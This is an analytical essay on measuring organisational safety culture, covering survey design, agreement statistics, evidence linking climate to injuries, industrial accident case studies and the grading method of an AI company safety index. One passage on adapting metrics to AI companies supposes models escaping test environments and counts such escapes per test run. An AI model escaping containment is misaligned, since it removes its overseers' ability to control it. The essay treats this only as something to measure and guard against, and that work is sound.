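This way of choosing statements also works better for attitudes than for facts. Suppose a draft questionnaire for an AI company includes "a manager overrode a safety objection on my project this year". Most staff would not know and few would say yes, so the answers would correlate weakly with those to the other statements. A designer following the usual rules would drop the statement, although it might be the most informative one in the survey.

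To score a questionnaire, researchers reverse the ratings of negative statements and then take the average of all the ratings. On a five-point scale, a 5 for "it is difficult to discuss mistakes here" counts as a 1. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) also reports the percentage of staff who agree slightly or strongly. This percentage can make a ward look better than it is. If everyone on a ward agrees slightly with every positive statement, the ward is 100% positive, but its average is only 4 out of 5.

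### How the questionnaires differ

The scale that Zohar and Luria used has separate statements about top management and about the direct supervisor, so it can show when a team trusts the company's leaders but not its own boss, or the reverse.

NOSACQ-50, which specialists from several Nordic countries developed around 2010, has 22 statements about management and 28 about the workers themselves. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* reports that 21 of the 50 are negative, so nobody can get a high score by agreeing with everything. Each statement has four possible answers, none of them neutral. *Perceived health, musculoskeletal disorders, work conditions and safety climate*, a study of healthcare workplaces, counts an average above 3.30 on a dimension as good. Morrow and colleagues are more cautious and write that nobody has established a threshold for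 a healthy safety culture. The average at the nuclear plants was 5.61 out of 7, which would be hard to interpret without other plants for comparison.

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, used in hospitals and clinics, covers six subjects, including teamwork, perceptions of management and whether staff recognise how stress affects their work. It derives from a questionnaire for airline crews.

| Questionnaire | Who answers | Format | Example, paraphrased |
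|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar and Luria's scale | Factory workers | Separate sets on top management and the direct supervisor | Managers stay strict about safety when work falls behind schedule |
| NOSACQ-50 | Workers in many industries | 50 statements, four possible answers | Management makes sure that everyone gets the safety information they need |
| Safety Attitudes Questionnaire | Hospital and clinic staff | 60 statements, five possible answers | Mistakes are hard to discuss in this unit |
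| US nuclear survey | Plant staff and long-term contractors | 60 statements after cuts, seven possible answers plus "don't know" | Nuclear safety comes before production goals at this site |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, surveys its own staff. It is closer to an AI company because its employees mostly make judgements about technology, and other people suffer if they are wrong. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, an FAA engineer who blew the whistle over the Boeing 737 Max said that junior staff could offer opinions when asked but otherwise had to "sit down and shut up". Congress then required the agency to survey the safety culture of its aviation safety branch every year. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as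 a novel survey designed for a regulator. According to the FAA's data management plan, *2024 AVS Safety Culture Assessment DMP* (2025), a research division of the agency's own medical institute generated the data, but employees who are afraid of the agency might prefer to give their answers to an outside body.

A scale made up of plausible questionnaire statements may not be useful. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that, at one plant, a special safety culture scale failed to distinguish between groups that should have differed.

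### From individuals to groups

An average describes a group's climate only if members of the group see roughly the same thing. Researchers check this with an index of within-group agreement:

r = 1 − (observed variance / variance expected from random answers)

If people chose among five equally likely answers at random, the variance would be (5² − 1)/12, or 2.0. A group whose answers have a variance of 0.5 therefore has an index of 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. Complete agreement gives 1, and random answers give about 0. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, required an index of at least 0.70, or an acceptable result on a similar measure, before treating the average of individual answers as a group's climate.

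Suppose a team of 20 rates the statement "managers act on safety concerns". Five people choose 2, ten choose 3 and five choose 4. The average is 3, the variance is 0.5 and the index is 0.75, which means the team agrees that its managers' record is middling.

Now suppose the team consists of ten managers, half of whom choose 4 and half 5, and ten engineers, half of whom choose 1 and half 2. The average is still 3, although nobody chose 3. The variance is 2.5 and the index is −0.25, so the answers are more divided than random ones would be. Within each group, however, the index is 0.88. The managers may have given the approved answer, or they may have resolved conflicts in ways that looked reasonable to them and reckless to the engineers. Either way, the three-point gap between the two groups' averages is the main finding, and a report that gave only the overall average would hide it.

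High agreement can mislead too. If everyone in an AI company knows that 1, 2 and 3 are unwelcome answers and chooses between 4 and 5 at random, the variance is 0.25 and the index is 0.88. Staff would then appear to have a strong shared climate when all they share is knowing which answers to avoid. The calculation assumes that people with no real opinion would use the whole scale, and social desirability bias makes that assumption doubtful.

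Researchers also need to know whether groups differ. Morrow and colleagues found that the nuclear plants did, but their figures imply that differences between plants accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individuals' overall scores. The plant averages were still fairly stable because each came from about 46 respondents, which gave a reliability of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. If teams in an AI company differed as little as the plants did, the average for a team of eight would have a reliability of only about 0.32.

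Some workplaces show much larger differences. Sexton and colleagues surveyed 10,843 people in 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. One in five said it was difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the proportion ranged from none in some areas to half in others. The same researchers had found in aviation that safety attitudes generally varied more between the fleets and departments of one airline than between airlines.

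### How well climate predicts injuries

Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies of workplace safety. Individuals who reported a better safety climate had slightly fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.14. For groups, the correlation was −0.39. Both figures are corrected for measurement error. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in injuries that climate accounted for, which was about 2% between individuals and 15% between groups. Part of the gap is probably because averaging a group's answers cancels out some of the differences in individuals' outlook. Injuries are also rare, so chance affects an individual's record more than a group's.

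In *Safety at Work*, another meta-analysis, Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011) compared the demands of jobs with the resources they provide. The type of demand that mattered most differed by industry. A supportive environment, which is a broader idea than safety climate, explained the most variation in every industry they examined. That consistency gives some support for using similar questions in a new industry, though software laboratories were not typical of the workplaces that safety researchers had studied.

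Zohar (2014) cites several meta-analyses, including these two, as evidence that safety climate predicts injuries at least as well as any other known indicator, including unguarded physical hazards. This is impressive, but climate ranks so high partly because no known indicator predicts injuries well.

A more serious difficulty is telling whether a poor safety climate leads to injuries or injuries lower the climate scores. Only 12 of the 90 studies in Christian and colleagues' analysis followed workplaces over time. In many studies, researchers ask workers about the current climate and then count injuries from the past year. A worker who saw a colleague lose a finger in March may well give management low marks in June, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that low marks predict injuries.

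Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, examined separately how well injuries predict later safety climate and how well climate predicts later injuries. About four-fifths of the 53 results they collected concerned injuries that had happened before the survey. For groups, injuries predicted later climate (a correlation of −0.29) slightly better than climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and with only ten or eleven samples behind each correlation, it could easily be chance. They conclude that injuries and climate probably influence each other.

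A correlation of −0.24 is weak for forecasting. Among 200 workplaces, roughly 58 of the 100 with the poorer climate scores would go on to have more injuries than the typical workplace, compared with 50 if the scores were useless. The results also varied so much between studies that in some settings the true relationship might be zero. The forecasts were weaker when studies counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because managers, equipment and the climate itself had changed in the meantime. AI companies change faster than most factories, so their scores may be out of date within months.

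Some parts of the questionnaires predicted injuries better than others. Staff's perception of management's commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries, and it was the only part whose relationship with injuries was consistent across studies. Ratings of safety procedures correlated at +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results fit the distinction between stated and enacted priorities, although the figure for procedures comes from only four samples. Similarly, Morrow (2009) found that rail workers' reported safety behaviour was more strongly related to tension between getting the work done and doing it safely than to the two other aspects of climate in the study.

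Beus and colleagues also found that many questionnaires contained statements about how dangerous the job was. These statements increased the correlation with past injuries, but a job such as firefighting can be dangerous even with an employer that takes safety seriously. A survey of an AI company could easily repeat the mistake by asking staff whether advanced AI is dangerous and treating their answers as a judgement of the company.

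### When injuries go unreported

Injury records also depend on the workplace climate. Employees may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus, according to a 2009 US Government Accountability Office report cited by Beus and colleagues.

Injury records would still rank workplaces roughly correctly if every workplace missed the same proportion of injuries, but a poor safety climate can discourage reporting. Suppose 20 people get hurt at a plant with a poor climate, and 12 of them are too afraid to report it. At a similar plant with a good climate, 10 people get hurt and 9 report it. The records show 8 injuries at the worse plant and 9 at the better one. Enough cases like this would make a questionnaire look useless for predicting injuries even if it measured the climate perfectly.

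Fear can also create the correlation researchers hope to find. If frightened staff hide their injuries and give flattering answers, their plant will have a high climate score and a clean record, just as a safe plant would. The published correlations may therefore be too weak or too strong. Christian and colleagues found that group climate had a correlation of −0.42 with injuries in medical and official records and −0.21 with injuries that workers reported to researchers. The second figure comes from only two samples, with 63 groups in total, which is too few to show which kind of record is better.

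### The nuclear plants

Morrow and colleagues had better outcome data than most researchers, because nuclear plants and their regulator record many kinds of problems less serious than an accident. The researchers compared each plant's average survey score with eleven measures of performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and again in 2011. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, always in the expected direction.

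| Measure of plant performance | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | Correlation with overall score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

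Of the eleven outcomes, only the staff accident rate, the one usually used in this field, had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. A plant can evidently have few falls and sprains and still run its reactor poorly. Complaints to the regulator had the closest link with a single factor, the questioning attitude. Plants where staff saw less of it had more complaints in both years, perhaps because people who cannot get an answer inside the plant look for one outside.

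The researchers calculated 220 correlations from ten scores, eleven measures and two years, so some would look significant by chance. The 2010 figures also include months before the survey, so staff may have been reacting to trouble they already knew about. Still, a low score in 2010 was associated with more shutdowns and closer supervision by the regulator in 2011, which is about the closest this literature comes to what an outsider would want to know about an AI company.

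The least useful factor was personal responsibility, which included the statement "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". It averaged 6.54 out of 7, varied little between plants, and did not correlate significantly with most of the performance measures. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people rate their own attitudes more favourably than those of their colleagues or employer. AI staff would probably also agree almost unanimously with "I take safety seriously", so a survey should leave that statement out.

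### Adapting the method to AI companies

The hardest part is finding an outcome to replace injuries, because AI staff seldom get hurt at work. The nuclear study and *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010), which related climate to process-safety incidents in hazardous industry over a year, suggest using failures of control. For an AI company, these might include models that get out of a test environment, alerts that nobody investigates within a set time, safety tests still unfinished at launch, and known weaknesses that recur after a supposed repair.

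Each count would need a denominator. The nuclear regulator counts unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, and an AI company could count escapes per thousand test runs. Under-reporting would still be a problem, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks. Outsiders could get around this by planting harmless faults without warning and recording what proportion the staff catch and report, since a company could not improve that figure by looking less carefully.

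Each questionnaire statement should also name the hazard it covers. Factory workers know what an injury is, but at an AI company "safety" can mean preventing offensive answers, protecting users' data, preventing models from helping with weapons or keeping control of the models. An engineer who works on content filters might truthfully report that safety gets everything it needs, while a colleague who tests models for hacking ability truthfully reports the opposite.

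The history of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire suggests that adapting a questionnaire for AI companies will take a lot of rewriting. When its designers adapted an airline questionnaire for medicine, they found only about a quarter of the original statements useful and drafted more than 100 new ones. Statements about speaking up, discussing mistakes and managers' reactions should need only small changes for AI companies, but those about protective equipment will not carry over. Other statements are relevant in principle but make it too easy to give the approved answer, and would work better as questions about events.

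| Existing statement, paraphrased | Possible version for an AI company |
|---|---|
| It is hard to speak up about a problem with patient care | It is hard to speak up about a dangerous result in a model test |
| Safety comes before production goals | In the past year, did anyone raise a safety concern about a launch you worked on? If so, did the company delay the launch, change it or go ahead as planned? |
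| Managers stay strict about safety when work falls behind schedule | When a safety test last ran late, did managers move the release date, shorten the test or release the model first? |
| It is my responsibility to raise concerns | Did you raise a safety concern this year, and did anyone tell you what happened to it? |

The question about launches has two parts because "no launch was delayed" could mean that managers ignored every concern or that nobody had one. A delay may not have been for safety either, since companies also postpone launches over bugs, costs and shortages of computing power. An outsider should therefore compare the answers with the project's records.

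Once investors or regulators compare scores, managers will have a reason to raise them directly. They could hold the survey just after paying bonuses, or leave out contractors and teams known for complaining. In the nuclear survey, random sampling from staff lists that included long-term contractors limited this kind of selection, but it could not stop managers from telling people what a good score would mean for the company.

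Researchers could not establish even a well-designed questionnaire's predictive validity by comparing AI companies, because there are too few of them. With five companies, a correlation would need to be stronger than 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, more than twice the figure that Christian and colleagues found for groups. If five companies produced a correlation of −0.39, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.95 to +0.75, so good scores might go with far fewer incidents or with many more. A researcher would need about 134 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24. Morrow and colleagues mention a study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations in which the correlations were in the expected direction, but the sample was too small for them to reach significance.

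Comparing teams gives a larger sample than comparing companies. If five companies each surveyed 30 teams with the same questions and gave the incident records to an outside researcher, the 150 teams would be enough to detect a modest correlation between poor safety climate and incidents. That correlation would not show whether one company is safer than another. The researcher would also have to account for the work each team does. A team that tests models for hacking ability will have more incidents than one that maintains the billing system, however good its climate, so the fairest comparison may be between a team's record this year and its record last year.

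## Accidents at organisations that had been surveyed

When there are too few companies for statistics, individual accidents offer a rougher check on surveys. Several organisations had a serious accident not long after surveying their staff about safety, and investigators then described how those organisations had been working. Some of the surveys had missed the problems investigators described, while others had found them but managers did too little in response, which a better questionnaire could not have fixed.

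### Snorre A

Snorre A is an oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea, which Statoil (now Equinor) took over in 2003. On 28 November 2004, workers were pulling tubing out of a damaged well, and the movement sucked up gas from below. The gas escaped through the seabed and rose around the platform. Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on board, and the 35 who stayed stopped the flow the next morning by pumping heavy mud down the well (Lindberg, *Blowout on Snorre A*). The gas never caught fire, but Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority concluded that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident.

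Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture in 2003, with favourable results. In *Assessing safety culture*, Stian Antonsen compared these results with two investigations of the blowout, whose findings were very different. The authority found that staff had ignored the company's own rules, assessed risks poorly and breached the requirements for the barriers that keep gas in a well, and that managers had not been involved enough. Statoil's internal inquiry, which Equinor (2005) summarises, also blamed poor planning and a poor appreciation of risk. Antonsen concluded that such surveys have little value for predicting accidents.

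He trusted the investigators' description more than the survey. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) summarises his argument that an organisation investigates an accident thoroughly because it badly wants to find the cause. Nobody has the same motive to look hard during a routine survey, when nothing seems wrong. The survey also asked for ratings on a five-point scale, which reveal little about how people work.

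Another possible reason is that the survey covered the wrong people. Of the 28 breaches of regulations that the authority listed, 21 occurred on land during planning, whereas the survey covered the platform. The crew could have answered accurately about their own work without knowing what the planners had skipped. The authority praised the crew members who stayed on board to fight the blowout. But some of the crew had complaints. The platform's chief safety delegate said afterwards that its successive owners had driven Snorre A like a car with "the accelerator right down and insufficient maintenance". A complaint like that can easily go unnoticed in an average of mostly favourable ratings.

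### Hindsight

The delegate and the investigators all spoke after the blowout, and people judge events differently once they know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, and could not set the knowledge aside when he asked them to. Accident investigators are prone to this hindsight bias too. They also look for failures, and a determined team could probably find some on any platform. The 28 breaches at Snorre A would be more informative if someone had counted the breaches on a similar platform that had no blowout.

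Investigators can also reason in a circle about culture. *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) examines how the Norwegian authority used the word in reports on five other incidents. In one report, on a worker who died between two containers in 2002, the investigators treated widespread rule-breaking as a sign of poor culture and then listed culture among the causes of the rule-breaking. This ignores other explanations, such as procedures that do not fit the job. A verdict of "poor safety culture" may therefore mean only that people broke rules before an accident. The authority became wary of the term after companies and trade unions complained.

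Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues repeated Antonsen's comparison with a more careful survey. In September 2013 they surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, and 31 of its 76 members replied. Each of the 28 items offered five descriptions of behaviour, neutrally worded and in random order, so that the approved answer would not be obvious. The results suggested a mature safety culture. On one item, 63% chose a description in which the squadron trusted crews to break rules for the sake of safety.

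A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. Investigators found that the crew had chosen their own parking spot and carried on without help from the marshaller, who guides helicopters on the ground. The co-pilot had noticed the post but not mentioned it. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues argue that the survey predicted safety inversely, because the qualities it rated as mature had helped cause the accident.

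A single accident cannot support that conclusion. Suppose careless squadrons have a 10% chance of such an accident in a year and careful ones a 5% chance. Someone who was 80% confident that this squadron was careful should still be 67% confident after the accident. The findings of the survey and the investigation are also more consistent than they seem. Staff reported that crews used their own judgement, and this crew did. The investigators counted that freedom as a fault, but they already knew about the rotor strike. The co-pilot also had a reason to stay silent, because the post seemed far enough away.

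### Texas City

Consultants reported on the safety culture at BP's Texas City refinery before the explosion there, so hindsight could not have distorted their findings. The explosion, on 23 March 2005, killed 15 people and injured at least 170. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the head of the refinery had asked for the assessment in late 2004 to establish the "brutal facts". The consultants, from the Telos Group, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including members of the leadership team and 69 supervisors.

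The consultants reported in January 2005 that the refinery rewarded production and keeping to budget "before anything else". Most people there saw the many unsafe conditions as proof that cost-cutting and production mattered more than protection. The consultants had never encountered such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve". Senior contractors pointed out hazards that they said would not be found at other plants in the area. Their evidence was especially useful because, unlike most employees, they could make that comparison.

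The head of the refinery accepted the report's findings, and in February the site's managers presented the main ones to senior BP executives. The head had also fought a 25% budget cut for 2005 and recovered less than half of the money. But on 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head sent supervisors a summary of the findings together with the news that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

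That claim relied on the rate of personal injuries. A BP vice-president later said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. These rates mostly reflect everyday accidents such as falls, so they are a poor measure of process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances under control inside the equipment.

Other figures available at the refinery were much worse. Substances escaped from equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. By the end of 2004 the site had completed only 33% of the follow-up actions from its investigations of process-safety incidents. The manager responsible for process safety noted that completion rates had fallen since 2003, when they stopped counting towards bonuses.

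The assessment identified the danger, but the executives who controlled spending relied on a more reassuring number. Two months was also a short time to repair an ageing plant, although managers had been receiving similar warnings since 2002. An AI company could make the same mistake if it took a fall in offensive chatbot answers as evidence that its most capable models were under control.

### Deepwater Horizon

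On 20 April 2010 a blowout and explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. BP was leasing the rig from Transocean, which had commissioned a safety survey. From 12 to 16 March, two inspectors from the Lloyd's Register Group held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers on board, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times reporting.

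Workers told the inspectors that they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", and some blamed unreliable equipment on managers who put drilling ahead of maintenance, according to extracts published by the Society of Environmental Journalists. In Safety News Alert's *Report on BP spill*, a figure from the national commission that investigated the disaster shows that 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Chernoff (2010), in *Study*, quotes a summary that linked this fear "specifically to the reporting of dropped objects" but described the rig's overall safety management as "relatively strong". Someone who read only that verdict would have missed the problems the workers described.

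The complaint about maintenance proved relevant. The US Coast Guard later found that poor maintenance, inadequate training and bypassed alarms had prevented the crew from shutting down the well, and blamed Transocean's "poor safety culture" (*US Coast Guard slams Transocean*, 2011). The survey was less informative about the cause of the blowout. The national commission traced it to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, according to Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture* (2011), but the inspectors had interviewed only Transocean's workers, who made up 79 of the 126 people on the rig on the day of the explosion.

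The survey's clearest warning, about dropped objects, concerned personal safety, since they mainly threaten whoever is standing below. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had concentrated on worker injury rates and neglected the wider hazards of drilling. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that one of the board's investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City.

Hindsight probably does not explain the reports of fear on Transocean's rigs, because two teams found similar problems on different rigs before the disaster. One was a team of British inspectors, who visited four of the company's North Sea rigs in 2009 and found many strengths, but also a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", according to SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*. But nobody knows how many other rigs would have produced equally worrying comments in 2010 without later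 having a blowout.

### Assessments made after an accident

After the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to appoint an independent panel. Former US Secretary of State James Baker led the panel, and BP paid for it. The panel used interviews, refinery visits, a survey and documents (Rodriguez, 2011, *Impact of BP Baker Report*). It assessed all five of BP's American refineries, so it could compare Texas City with four that had not had the same disaster. Izundu reported the panel's conclusion that BP had failed to make process safety a core value across the five refineries, and had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. The panel's members knew about the explosion, but they had less reason to see its causes in everything they found at the other four refineries.

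The panel also recommended that an independent monitor report on BP's progress every year for at least five years (Chemical Processing's *Panel blasts BP's safety practices*). The panel published its questionnaire for others to use. Two years later, Rodriguez surveyed 384 subscribers to a mailing list on process safety. They thought the panel's findings applied well beyond BP, but reported that few organisations had used the questionnaire.

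The FAA surveyed its aviation safety office in late 2019, after two Boeing 737 Max airliners had crashed. It did not publish the results, so the National Academies had to rely on extracts leaked to the press. About a quarter of the office's roughly 7,000 staff responded, and nearly half of those disagreed that the agency bases its safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. Because the other three-quarters did not respond, the share of all staff who disagreed could be anywhere from about 12% to 87%. Staff also answered knowing about the crashes, so hindsight may have affected their views.

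The comments from staff are more informative than the percentages. Employees described an unwritten code that favoured a more "liberal-minded" attitude to risk. They also said that companies would appeal to senior managers or Congress if FAA staff seemed to be getting in the way. One compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". An assessor could check these claims by counting how often managers reversed an engineer's decision after a company complained.

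Congress also ordered a review of safety culture at Boeing. An expert panel began work in 2023 and reported in February 2024, about seven weeks after a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, conducted more than 250 interviews and met staff at six sites. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the unit of employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf, which made it harder to retaliate against them, but the panel warned that managers could still do so through decisions about pay and layoffs. A survey could have shown that employees feared retaliation, but the panel had to examine how the company worked to learn whether that fear was justified.

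### How to run a mixed assessment

The two favourable results, at Snorre A and in the helicopter squadron, came from questionnaires alone. At Texas City and on the Deepwater Horizon, the assessors also talked to staff and heard about worn equipment, production pressure and fear. Four cases are too few to show that interviews explain the difference, but combining methods with different weaknesses makes sense, and the National Academies recommend it. Their review found that long periods of observation reveal the most about a culture but take a lot of time and money, while surveys are cheap but tend to capture surface impressions.

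SSM (2009), a study for Sweden's radiation safety authority, cautions that there is no easy step-by-step model for evaluating organisations of this kind, but the IAEA's 2016 self-assessment manual for nuclear operators gives a sensible order of work. First, the leaders agree to the assessment and appoint a team that has members from different parts of the organisation and some expertise in culture. The team plans the work and tells staff why it is asking questions and how it will protect their answers. It then gathers evidence in five ways, each of which an AI company could adapt.

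| Method | Possible use at an AI company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Trace a sample of safety objections through messages, test reports and launch decisions | People may avoid putting sensitive matters in writing |
| Questionnaire | Ask everyone the same questions and compare teams and ranks | Staff may know the approved answer |
| Interviews | Ask several people separately how a particular decision came about | Managers may influence who takes part |
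| Focus groups | Ask people of similar rank to explain the survey results | Staff may not speak freely in front of colleagues |
| Observation | Attend launch meetings and spend time with on-call staff | People may be more careful when someone is watching |

The team analyses the evidence from each method separately before combining it, so that one vivid interview does not influence how it interprets everything else. It then describes the culture by looking for recurring themes and contradictions. Afterwards it compares that description with the IAEA's account of a strong safety culture, which includes clear leadership and clear accountability for safety. Assessors who started with the IAEA's account might notice only the things it lists.

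For example, suppose 85% of an AI company's staff agree that anyone can delay a launch over a safety concern, and managers say the same in interviews. But the people who test the models say they have stopped asking for delays. Records show they requested four last year and got none. At two launch meetings, an observer hears people settle the release date before anyone presents the test results. The most important finding is that managers and testers disagree, and the records support the testers.

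An assessment should compare departments as well as ranks. Most of the problems at Snorre A began on land, which shows why an assessment should follow a decision through every group that contributed to it. At an AI company, those groups might include the people who set the release date, those who run the tests and those who monitor the model after launch.

The team then discusses its findings with staff, managers decide what to change, and a later assessment checks whether the changes worked. In 2009, Norway's rail regulator gave the national rail administration a three-year safety authorisation on condition that it improved its safety management and culture. The consultancy Det Norske Veritas assessed the culture, monitored the improvements and planned a second assessment 18 months after the first (Rolfsen, 2017, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety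 culture*). Linking the authorisation to improvement gave managers a reason to act on bad results.

The National Academies advise an organisation to keep ownership of its assessment, because employees may otherwise doubt that managers take it seriously, and managers who are involved are more likely to act. This suits a company that wants to improve, but it gives outsiders less reason to believe the results, since managers could choose which meetings the assessment team attends, withhold documents or soften the report. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to manage the improvements while an outside team controls the evidence and the report.

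## Ratings, questionnaires and staff polls of AI companies

Outsiders rarely get the interviews, internal records and access to meetings they would need to fully assess an AI company's safety culture. They mostly compare companies by grading published documents, sending companies questionnaires or polling people who work in the industry. A company can therefore raise its score by writing a better policy, or lower it by no longer answering questions, without changing its decisions about safety.

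### How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the broadest ratings. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute first collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts, who the institute says are volunteers, then grades the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). Panel members grade only the areas that match their expertise. The institute averages their grades in each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score.

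Indicators have no fixed weights within an area, so one grader might base a company's governance grade largely on its treatment of whistleblowers and another on who controls the board. The areas have equal weight, although some have many more indicators than others. If graders gave every indicator in an area the same weight, each of the four on governance would count two and a half times as much as each of the ten on information sharing.

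The areas also differ in how much they reflect conduct and how much they reflect wording.

| Area | Indicators | Main evidence | Conduct or wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | Conduct, mostly as companies describe it |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, incidents, military work | Mostly conduct |
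| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published frameworks | Wording |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategies, internal monitoring, published research | Both |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policies, past disputes with staff | Both |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosures, voluntary pledges, positions on regulation | Conduct, though much of it consists of publishing and signing things |

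Two of the information-sharing indicators partly measure a company's relations with the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 open letter the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. A company could take safety very seriously and still oppose such a ban.

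No company scored above a C+ overall.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Grade | Answered the questionnaire? | Quality of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes, but skipped whistleblowing | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | 0.5 |
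| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | 0.5 |

News stories such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the letter grades, which exaggerate some differences and hide others. The institute seems to round letters down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If four people graded each area, one of them could have closed that gap by raising OpenAI from a C to a B− in a single area. The full report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in a table and C+ in the text. OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition is weak evidence of a real change, especially as the institute had since added two indicators and a new grader.

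The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the graders agreed. A C could mean that every grader thought a company mediocre, or that some thought it good and others terrible. Researchers check for agreement among staff before they treat their average rating as a group's safety climate.

### What happens to a company that does not answer

The questionnaire has 34 questions, mostly multiple choice: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on internal use of models, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. It goes to the company, not to a sample of its staff. Whoever fills it in knows that experts will grade the answers and the Future of Life Institute will publish them. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The answers are therefore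 mostly evidence of how much a company says it prioritises safety, although some describe arrangements that an outsider could check, such as which organisations tested a model.

The five companies that answered have the five highest overall scores. This is probably both because companies with better practices are more willing to describe them and because describing practices raises the score. The index can't be used to separate these two effects.

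Not answering the questionnaire directly lowers a company's score only slightly. Answering is one of ten indicators in an area that makes up a sixth of the overall score. If graders weighted those ten equally, going from an F to an A+ on that indicator would raise the overall score by about 0.07 points. Z.ai answered part of the questionnaire, and its chief executive had signed the letter on superintelligence, but the company still got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

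The indirect penalty is larger, because the institute gives no points where it has no information. It rates whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. Neither Google DeepMind nor Mistral has published a full policy. Google DeepMind described its policy in the questionnaire, and Google's public code of conduct covers some of the same topics. It scored 5.6, almost as much as Anthropic, which has published a policy. Mistral says publicly that it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it did not answer the questionnaire and scored 0.5. That score doesn't show whether Mistral's policy is poor or as good as Google DeepMind's.

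The same problem affects single items. OpenAI answered that it acknowledges whistleblowers' reports within seven days, and scored 10. The other eight companies scored 0, which could mean that they are slow or that they have not stated a deadline.

Giving zero for missing information stops companies from gaining by hiding a bad policy, but it also makes the score partly a measure of openness. Publishing a range would be clearer, because readers could see how much of a low score comes from bad answers and how much from missing ones. Suppose a company discloses enough for the institute to rate ten of the 29 items, and those ten average 8. With every item weighted equally, the company would score about 2.8 if the other 19 deserved zero and 9.3 if they were all perfect.

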